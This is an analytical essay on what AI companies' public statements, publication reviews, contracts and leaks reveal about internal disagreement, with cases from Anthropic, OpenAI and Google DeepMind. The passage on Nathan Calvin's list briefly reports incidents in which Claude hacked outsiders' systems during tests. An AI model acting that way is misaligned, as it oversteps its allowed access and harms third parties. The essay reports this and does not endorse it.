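In 2022, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind's alignment team published her colleagues' reactions to a list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Their opinions differed, and her post went through the list showing which arguments the participants accepted and which they didn't. She warned that these were individual opinions and didn't represent the whole team, as only some of its members had taken part. The post gives a better idea of the range of opinion in the laboratory than a jointly written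 paper would, because co-authors have to settle on one text.

Switching from "we" to "I" can serve as a disclaimer. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, supported him in a public post. Axios quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and then that "I personally think" the chance is above 10% within the next decade. He may have switched to "I" for the number because he knew his colleagues would accept the weaker claim, "could", but dispute 10%, or he may have been following the convention of giving probabilities as personal estimates.

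Hubinger returned to the plural when he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This statement reports the state of the company's work, which he is well placed to know as head of alignment science. A colleague far more optimistic about the risk could still agree with it.

### "Many of us", "most of us"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's first long account of why it exists, is unusually careful about who believes what. The writers use "we believe" for their reasons for founding the company. For the forecast behind those reasons, they write that "many of us" thought rapid AI progress likely, and that "most of us" had grown more convinced it would continue. Taken literally, "most of us" implies that a minority had not, which few company texts admit. But people also use the phrase simply to sound modest,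 and the writers don't mention counting how many of them held each view.

Anthropic is more explicit in a footnote. The company expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold over five years. An increase of about 250 times had accounted for most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Anthropic reports that "the vast majority of internal disagreement" on this subject concerned extrapolating from that improvement to the effects of the expected growth. So its staff accepted the same figures but interpreted them differently, much as Federal Reserve officials with identical forecasts differed over how the economy worked.

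The footnote doesn't show how many people disagreed or how far apart their views were. Disclosing a technical dispute about extrapolation also carries little risk of embarrassment, and a company that does so might still not disclose a dispute over whether it should be building frontier models at all.

The writers admitted the disagreement, then settled on a claim that most of the disputants could probably accept, a "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within ten years. Someone who put the chance at 15% could sign that, and so could someone who put it at 90%. How much a reader can learn from such a claim depends on its strength. Suppose two companies each ask 1,000 employees for the probability of human-level AI within ten years. At the first, everyone answers 40%. At the second, 500 answer 5% and 500 answer 75%, so the average is also 40%.

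| Sentence in the company's statement | Employees who accept it, first company | Employees who accept it, second company |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-level AI could arrive within ten years" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "The chance is greater than 10%" | 1,000 | 500 |
| "It is more likely than not" | 0 | 500 |

A sentence saying that something "could" happen can match everyone's opinion at a united company and at a deeply split one, so hedges are unreliable signs of disagreement. A hedge may hide a disagreement, but people also hedge when they all share the same uncertainty. A statement with a number in it is more useful, because some people at a split company would have to reject it.

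The research plan in *Core views* raises the same difficulty. Anthropic declines to take "a strong stance" on how hard it will be to make AI safe and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. The company planned research that would be useful in all three. An optimist and a pessimist could both work under this plan for years, and a single researcher who gave each scenario a one-in-three chance would have written the same plan. A split would show only when someone had to decide whether the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, in which Anthropic's stated role is to "sound the alarm".

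The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave and why, credits the philosopher Amanda Askell as its main author. In it, the company concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and it asks Claude to let the company know if it comes to disagree. Nearly everyone at Anthropic may agree with the concession, or the writers may have included it so that colleagues with doubts could accept the rest. The request to Claude doesn't show how much disagreement there is among the staff.

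### The change of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge goes back to *Core views*, in which the company said it planned to commit soon to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was still "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

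The February version keeps some promises to delay in an appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. The February version drops the promise for the case in between that most people in the industry worry about, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless.

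In the policy itself, Anthropic describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem", because if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the accompanying announcement (Anthropic, 2026), the company also cites slow action by governments and ambiguous results from its own tests. It says that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act.

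The phrase "internal uncertainty" need not mean internal disagreement, and the example that follows it suggests that it doesn't here. Anthropic's models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Every scientist at the company could have been unsure for these reasons. Unlike the 2023 footnote, the 2026 announcement did not use the word "disagreement".

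GovAI records a further justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, emphasized this problem when he defended the change at length in a personal capacity. He put learning from the old policy's design flaws first, and didn't regard the poor prospects for regulation as a recent discovery, whereas the new policy's introduction gives the most prominence to competition. These accounts are compatible, but they show that people who backed the same decision gave different reasons for it, as the members of List and Pettit's groups do.

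Karnofsky also wrote that he had been pressing for the change for about a year. This suggests that somebody needed persuading, though redrafting a complicated policy takes time even when nobody objects. He was enthusiastic about the change, but thought it was common to accept it as necessary and be sad about it. He did not say whether he meant colleagues or outsiders, and he gave no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many employees regretted the decision.

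Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. A company can reverse itself without any individual changing their mind if different people write the old and new versions. A revision also does not require the staff's agreement. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

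Comparing versions can also suggest internal disagreement where there was none. In the version stored in May 2025, Anthropic describes a process for employees to report violations of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The February 2026 version gives them a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to that officer, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Someone may have complained about the old arrangement, but any competent lawyer would have recommended the new one anyway.

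Leaders sometimes explain publicly why their position has changed. Sam Altman had predicted that AI would wipe out whole categories of jobs. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, he says he is "delighted to be wrong" because fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he expected. His change of view can be explained without assuming internal disagreement at OpenAI.

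### Texts that contradict each other

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to him at odds with its warnings about AI (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). One was a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. In the letter, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and not as evidence that the model had bad goals, but it later retreated from that explanation.

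The letter and the retreat may have come from people who disagreed. They may also have come from the same people, who knew more the second time, or from two departments that hadn't compared notes. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin that the company could have handled the letter better, along with two other items on the list, one of them a leaked draft of a federal AI bill. He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and gave his own list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic money. Those measures are costly signals (acts that an insincere person would be unlikely to pay for), so they are evidence about whether the leaders mean what they say, but not about how many employees agree with them.

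Contradictions between what a company publishes and what it lobbies for need to be read with the same care. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. His complaint is mainly about sincerity. Even if he is right, it is evidence of internal disagreement only if the people who wrote the messages objected to the lobbying. Dean Ball came closer to showing a difference inside OpenAI when he told Axios that his "preferred policy" on publicly reporting serious incidents was to have one, and that the company had none. But OpenAI says it is writing such a policy, so he may have been describing unfinished work rather than a disagreement.

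### Reviewers' comments in risk reports

In a risk report, an AI company sets out the dangers of its models and why it judges them acceptable. Risk reports are among the few company publications with a formal place for objections. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the danger that its Claude Opus 4 model might act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The company judged the risk to be very low but not zero. The nonprofit METR and an internal team that tests such arguments reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. Both reviewers accepted the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

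The February 2026 policy made the pilot routine by requiring a report every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and separate internal reviewers check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate, and they pass the internal comments on to the board and the trust. The publication rules cover the report and any outside review but not the internal comments, so an employee's objection can reach the whole board without being published.

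Outside reviewers have more freedom. They must publish a written report saying whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and they may criticize the company's conduct as long as they keep its secrets. Individual reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone who works there. But a review is required only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that could, for instance, compress two years of AI progress into one.

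According to Mowshowitz, by late October 2026 METR had questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while affirming that the risk was low. As in the pilot, the reviewer disputed the argument but the conclusion stood. That is reassuring about the models under review, but less so about later ones. If a weak method gives the right answer because today's models can't yet do much harm, it may give the wrong answer for models that can.

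METR is outside the company, so its doubts are only indirect evidence of internal disagreement. They show that well-informed people can look at the same evidence and find the company's case for safety inadequate, which makes it more likely that some employees do too. Published comments from internal reviewers would be much better evidence. But the company picks those reviewers, and if they know their comments will be public, they may word them as carefully as the Fed's members worded theirs after 1993.

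### The share offering, and what editing removes

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 is weaker evidence of opinion than *Core views*, because legal liability shapes its warnings. A company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about, so its lawyers have reason to list dangers that hardly anyone on the staff expects, but less reason to say how many employees worry about each one.

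The filing's rule for a split among the seven founders does not show that they have disagreed. Lawyers write rules for deadlocks that nobody expects, and the founders would need one even if they had never quarrelled.

When many people must approve a document, most of the disagreement will be over sentences that were cut. Suppose a draft has 20 debatable sentences, each reviewer independently objects to one sentence in ten, and the editor deletes any sentence that draws an objection. With ten reviewers, about seven of the 20 sentences survive (20 × 0.9¹⁰). With 30 reviewers, about one does. Every reviewer can honestly endorse the published version, even though each objected to an average of two sentences in the draft. The published text would look the same if the author had written only that one sentence and all 30 reviewers had agreed with it from the start.

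Even an unsigned post can include awkward facts. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI disclosed that new security restrictions in August had cut the computing power going to experiments with Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week, and that increases for other models had made up about 85% of the drop. This is awkward for anyone who hoped that restricting one model would slow the company's research as a whole. But readers can't tell whether anyone argued for removing the disclosure, or what else the first draft contained. To find out, they would need to see the drafts, or at least know who had the power to delete material.

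## Approval rules, contracts and the freedom to speak

A draft at an AI company usually passes through several people who can delete material from it. A researcher shows a paper to her co-authors and then to a manager, who judges whether the result holds up and whether the team wants its name on it. Lawyers look for trade secrets and admissions that a plaintiff could quote in court. Communications and policy staff consider how journalists and legislators will read it. Someone senior then approves the paper, asks for changes or rejects it.

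Personal posts generally don't go through company approval. An engineer can write on social media in a personal capacity, but her contract still requires her to keep the company's secrets and may forbid her to criticize it.

Outsiders know some companies' rules better than others. Reporters read Google's internal webpages and correspondence from 2020, but for Google DeepMind in 2025 they relied on unnamed scientists. One departing OpenAI leader used his own name when he complained about review, but most of the other evidence about the company comes from anonymous staff and leaked messages. One Anthropic employee has published the terms he agreed with the company.

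### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google had long checked its scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. In December 2020, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a further review that Google had added that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as software that analyses faces or sorts people by race, gender or politics. The list had dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving cars and bias in Google's own services. Because the consultation came before the research, it could discourage researchers from studying a question at all, rather than only suppress their findings.

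Late in the process, a senior Google manager also told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what YouTube users see next. The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The researchers then removed every reference to Google's products. In their draft, they had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation, discriminate and polarize people politically. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

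In another paper, authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes after reviewers asked them to. A third group had found that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and cut a passage on how this might break copyright and privacy law, but published the finding. Google's lawyers could fairly have argued that computer scientists were not the right people to give a legal opinion. The change to the recommendation paper is harder to defend, because it reversed the impression readers would get of the technology.

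Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Its public website promised its scientists "substantial" freedom, but four staff researchers told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with studies of possible harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, led a 12-person AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru, who had left abruptly that month.

Gebru had co-written a paper arguing that AI mimicking human language could disadvantage marginalized groups. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. He also said Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, since too many checks could become cumbersome. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper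 had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

A journal referee might have made the same objection as Dean. But authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal, while an employee whose employer refuses permission usually can't publish it elsewhere. Gebru's paper did appear in March 2021, after she had left Google, and its authors included academics from outside the company.

Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Dave and Dastin's examples show that some Google papers changed under pressure, but not how many. Anyone who treats the published papers as a sample of what Google's scientists think has to allow for an unknown number of similar edits.

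### DeepMind's delayed papers

DeepMind built its reputation on open publication, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had become much stricter about publishing. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the story, lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals among the new rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They said the aim was to protect the company's lead over its competitors.

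DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. An embargo on a new training method is a normal commercial precaution, and it hides little about what the staff believe. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a more serious allegation from the scientists, that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

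Vanity would explain why a company might hide its own model's poor results, but not why it would hide a rival's. DeepMind's managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel in which each laboratory attacked the other's products. Whatever the reason, outside researchers lost evidence about how well the leading models worked. Even a six-month delay could make a paper much less useful, because by then DeepMind might have replaced the model it described.

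Seven people are a small fraction of DeepMind's scientists, and those with a grievance are the most likely to call a journalist. This biases their opinions of the rules more than their descriptions of them, because it is easier to exaggerate how stifling a procedure feels than to be wrong about whether it includes a six-month embargo.

### OpenAI's economists and the Kwon memo

The clearest complaint about OpenAI's review from a named person came from Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me", and that the constraints had "become too much" for him. His account is especially credible because he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules and thought some constraints were reasonable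 in a company.

When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other teams (Fortune, 2024). The team's economists joined a group under Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which draws on a WIRED investigation. The economists' findings on lost jobs could therefore affect policy debates that Lehane was trying to win. In a similar later change, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. These reporting lines put executives in a position to pressure researchers, but they aren't evidence that anyone did.

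Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and working as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He declined to comment to WIRED, so the public knows his words only through people who had seen the message. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which reprints part of WIRED's article, cites four anonymous sources who said that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing unwelcome economic findings and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Cunningham complained that good research had become difficult to publish, a much milder charge than falsifying results.

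Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo to staff. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the results of its work because it releases AI as well as studying it. The company should therefore "build the solutions" as well as point out problems, he said.

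There is a good argument for Kwon's advice. When a university economist forecasts that AI will eliminate a million jobs, readers ask whether the forecast is right. When OpenAI publishes the same forecast, they also ask what OpenAI will do about it, and a company with no answer looks helpless or callous. But if researchers have to wait until the company has an answer, they will wait longest to publish the findings that are hardest to address, which will often be the worst ones. Kwon didn't propose such a rule in the passages WIRED quoted, and a company could follow his advice by publishing the forecast first and working on a remedy afterwards.

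OpenAI's spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Some evidence supports him. OpenAI brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. In *The “How” and “Why”*, its economics team explains how it chooses topics and writes that AI already does some valuable work as well as or better than trained professionals, a finding those professionals may not welcome. But a team can publish more overall while publishing a smaller share of its bad news, so Friedlander's reply and the four anonymous accounts could both be accurate.

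### Speaking for oneself

Employees who post in a personal capacity avoid most of these reviewers, but their employer can still object. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted his ranking of AI models for writing code. He placed Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below several OpenAI models. He said the company told him the post contained confidential information and that he had to delete it or lose his job, so he resigned. This account comes from De Kraker alone. If it is accurate, xAI may have objected to the low ranking or to any mention of an unreleased product, although Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public.

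By contrast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained at length why he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He showed the post to both employers' communications teams before publishing it, but wrote that he spoke for neither employer.

The post contained harsher criticism than most outsiders would offer. Carlsmith saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that, and that everyone who worked there should face this fact. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let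 any company try with current knowledge. He believed that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because it could, for example, support sensible regulation and share evidence of danger, but he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He also thought that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

He also compared his views with "some kind of median Anthropic view" among his future colleagues, both leaders and staff. His impression was that he worried more about AI escaping human control, and he thought he might favour pushing harder for regulation. This is a newcomer's guess, but people joining a company rarely publish such comparisons.

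Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his own work there, such as the design of Claude's character. He can publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. A well-known writer whom a company is eager to hire can ask for such terms more easily than a junior engineer can. Carlsmith also expected some friction from informal social pressure, and wrote that serious limits on his writing would be a strong reason to leave.

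Readers can't tell whether either communications team asked for changes, but the published text shows that Anthropic would hire someone who said the company might help to destroy humanity, and let him say so. That criticism is broad and fairly close to the company's own warnings about AI, so Carlsmith's post is weak evidence of how Anthropic would react to a more specific one. An employee who wrote that last month's safety test of a particular model was inadequate, for example, would embarrass the company more and would probably have to use confidential information.

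### Promises not to criticize

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the exit papers also forbade them to mention the promise, and that those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Sam Altman apologized, saying that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause and would not cancel their equity.

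These terms affect how to interpret former employees' silence about OpenAI before 2024. Outsiders could reasonably take it as a mild sign of contentment, because they didn't know that speaking might cost a former employee a fortune. The agreement barred signers from disclosing that it existed. A public non-disparagement clause damages the evidence less, since readers can at least discount the silence of the people who signed it.

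In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and was removing them from its standard agreements. He added that people who had already signed were free to disclose that they had, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. By then, current and former employees of several companies had asked for similar freedom in the Right to Warn open letter.

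Google DeepMind's London staff took up the issue in autumn 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October because she opposed Google's growing military work, and told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her for life from criticizing the company. Colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some referred to George Orwell's *1984*. The Post had read one contract and interviewed two current employees. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) explains that the two stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

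Google replied that it doesn't enforce the ban against former employees, that new contracts no longer include the part that applies after employees leave, and that staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels. The employees want it to change existing contracts too. Their request is reasonable, because a later executive could decide to enforce any clause that remains. The newest recruits have the most freedom to speak after they leave, while longer-serving colleagues, who know more about the company's work, are still under the old terms. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought the clause served "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would uphold it.

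Google has not disclosed how many people the lifetime ban covers. That number would help outsiders decide how much to infer from the silence of former DeepMind staff.

### What whistleblower rules protect

Companies have written internal rules for people who want to report a danger. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic's scaling policy includes an anonymous reporting route, which the company revised in February 2026. These procedures send a complaint to someone inside the company who can investigate it, but they don't give the employee permission to publish it.

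California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer of frontier models may not prevent certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or punish them for doing so. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which Section 1107 of the California Labor Code (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or the public.

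How much protection someone has depends on their job. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report violations of the law itself, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks it is unclear who belongs to this smaller group. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could improve them by how it interprets the law.

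Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. An objection that might once have stopped with a manager can therefore reach the board, though outsiders still won't see it.

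In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to its AI Office. The EU's general protections for whistleblowers were due to cover such reports from August 2026. British law already protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they leave the job, but it doesn't cover every criticism of an employer.

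The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would let people warn Congress, the Justice Department or their boss about AI security flaws and violations, and anyone whose company punished them for it could win back their job with double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote in support. Yet Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

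None of these measures would have helped Cunningham much. Whistleblower laws cover reports of danger and lawbreaking, and most internal dissent is neither. A forecast of job losses doesn't report a catastrophic risk as California defines it, and a company can legally decline to publish such a forecast. The measures would also do little for an employee who thinks her company's public estimate of the danger is too low, or that most of her team dislikes its position on a bill. Separate California rules against controlling employees' political activities might protect her if she campaigned for the bill, but they don't require the company to disclose that its staff are divided.

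Employees also watch what happens to colleagues. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and they warned of a "chilling" effect on the remaining staff, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

### What review is for, and what it hides

Companies have good reasons to review what their employees publish. Review catches errors, keeps technical secrets from competitors, and can prevent a paper about defeating a model's safeguards from helping criminals. At a publicly traded company, an engineer's careless remark about the next model could mislead investors. A legislator who asks what OpenAI thinks of a bill also needs one answer, from someone who will be held responsible if it is false. None of these reasons requires reviewers to consider whether a true finding flatters the company, but those who check for secrets and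 errors can often object to tone as well.

The main drawback is that readers can't tell whether a company withheld a negative finding or its researchers never made one. Suppose a company's researchers carry out 20 studies in a year, ten favourable to its products and ten unfavourable. Reviewers approve nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones. The researchers notice, and the next year they mostly choose safer questions.

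| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies completed | 10 | 18 |
| Unfavourable studies completed | 10 | 2 |
| Favourable studies published | 9 | 17 |
| Unfavourable studies published | 3 | 2 |
| Share of all studies approved | 60% | 95% |
| Share of published studies that are favourable | 75% | 89% |

In the second year, the company could truthfully say that it approved 95% of its researchers' work, including every unfavourable study, yet its publications would give a more favourable picture than before. Approval figures are poor evidence that researchers are free unless we also know which projects they decided not to start. Google's 2020 rule, which required consultation before research began, could have had the same effect on its publications without anyone rejecting a paper.

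Outside evaluators have faced the same problem. In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that companies should not be able to edit the main findings that evaluators publish about them. OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

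Anthropic answered that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while firms new to the work need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually just cuts confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers when those cuts are large. Companies could easily extend that last practice to their own researchers. If Google's researchers had been free to say in their recommendation paper that they had changed its conclusions at the company's request, readers in 2020 would not have needed a leak to find out.

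## Leaked messages and court records

A leak or a lawsuit can reveal what editing removed from a public statement, such as the earlier arguments, who objected and what answers they got. The best-documented case at an AI company concerns OpenAI's June 1, 2026, post on political advocacy. Reporters later obtained messages in which employees and executives discussed the post, so outsiders can compare it with the internal dispute that produced it.

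### OpenAI's post of June 1, 2026

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It backs politicians friendly to the AI industry and campaigns against those who want stricter regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records that Gizmodo cites. The group expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026.

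By February 2026, some OpenAI employees were complaining about the company's connection to the super PAC Leading the Future. In May they took their complaints to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* relays one employee's account of a tense meeting at which staff pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. Drawing on internal Slack messages, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the company's answer for employees on June 1.

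In the post, OpenAI stated that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It denied directing the group or having any view into its operations. The central sentence, in bold type, was "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." OpenAI introduced the subject by writing that "there have been questions around Leading the Future", but didn't mention that its own staff were among those asking.

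Employees who commented in public sounded pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that he and his colleagues could now show the bold sentence to congressional staff. The reception on Slack was more mixed. Several employees replied to Kwon, and 24 colleagues added an "agree" reaction to one critic's message.

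Brockman wrote to the staff on June 11. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, relays a New York Times report that quotes the message. Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He said he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement. The New York Times reported the message on September 30, and Lovely's account of the wider Slack exchange appeared in Semafor on October 2.

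For almost four months, then, OpenAI's leaders had told the staff, but not the public, the news about the company's political ties that would have best supported its disclaimer. Brockman may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the super PAC's other donors, or to avoid looking as if he had given in to his employees. Anyone who read only OpenAI's published texts that summer would have missed both the objections and the concession.

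### What the post left out

The post also omitted Lehane's part in creating the group. According to Transformer, he was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates. People who work on AI policy also believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run it. Transformer asked OpenAI and the super PAC about this, and neither denied it. That is weaker than a confirmation, because press offices often decline to discuss such things.

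OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Lehane had already said he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year", and that he has no current involvement. That reply is compatible with the post, in which OpenAI wrote, in the present tense, that it "does not direct" the group and did not mention who had helped design it. Every sentence in the post could be accurate and still leave readers with a wrong idea of how separate the two organizations had been. Lehane had discussed his role with reporters, so OpenAI was not keeping it secret, but employees who read only the post would not have learned of it.

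Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, made the separation harder to believe. He texted Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was one of them. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with the two men at the top and not with him. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had ever paid for any of it, and OpenAI added that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. If so, someone inside the network was conflating the two, which the post had asked people not to do.

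Garrison Lovely, who broke the Semafor story, had argued a few weeks earlier in his newsletter, Obsolete, that some of OpenAI's employees were about the only people who believed the disclaimer. He quoted Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who wrote that congressional offices routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants", because an OpenAI executive funds the super PAC. Lovely thought the post helped the company even if it fooled nobody in Congress, because researchers are scarce and might leave if they felt responsible for the super PAC. The Slack messages support his claim that the post was partly for the staff, but they also suggest that not all of the staff accepted it.

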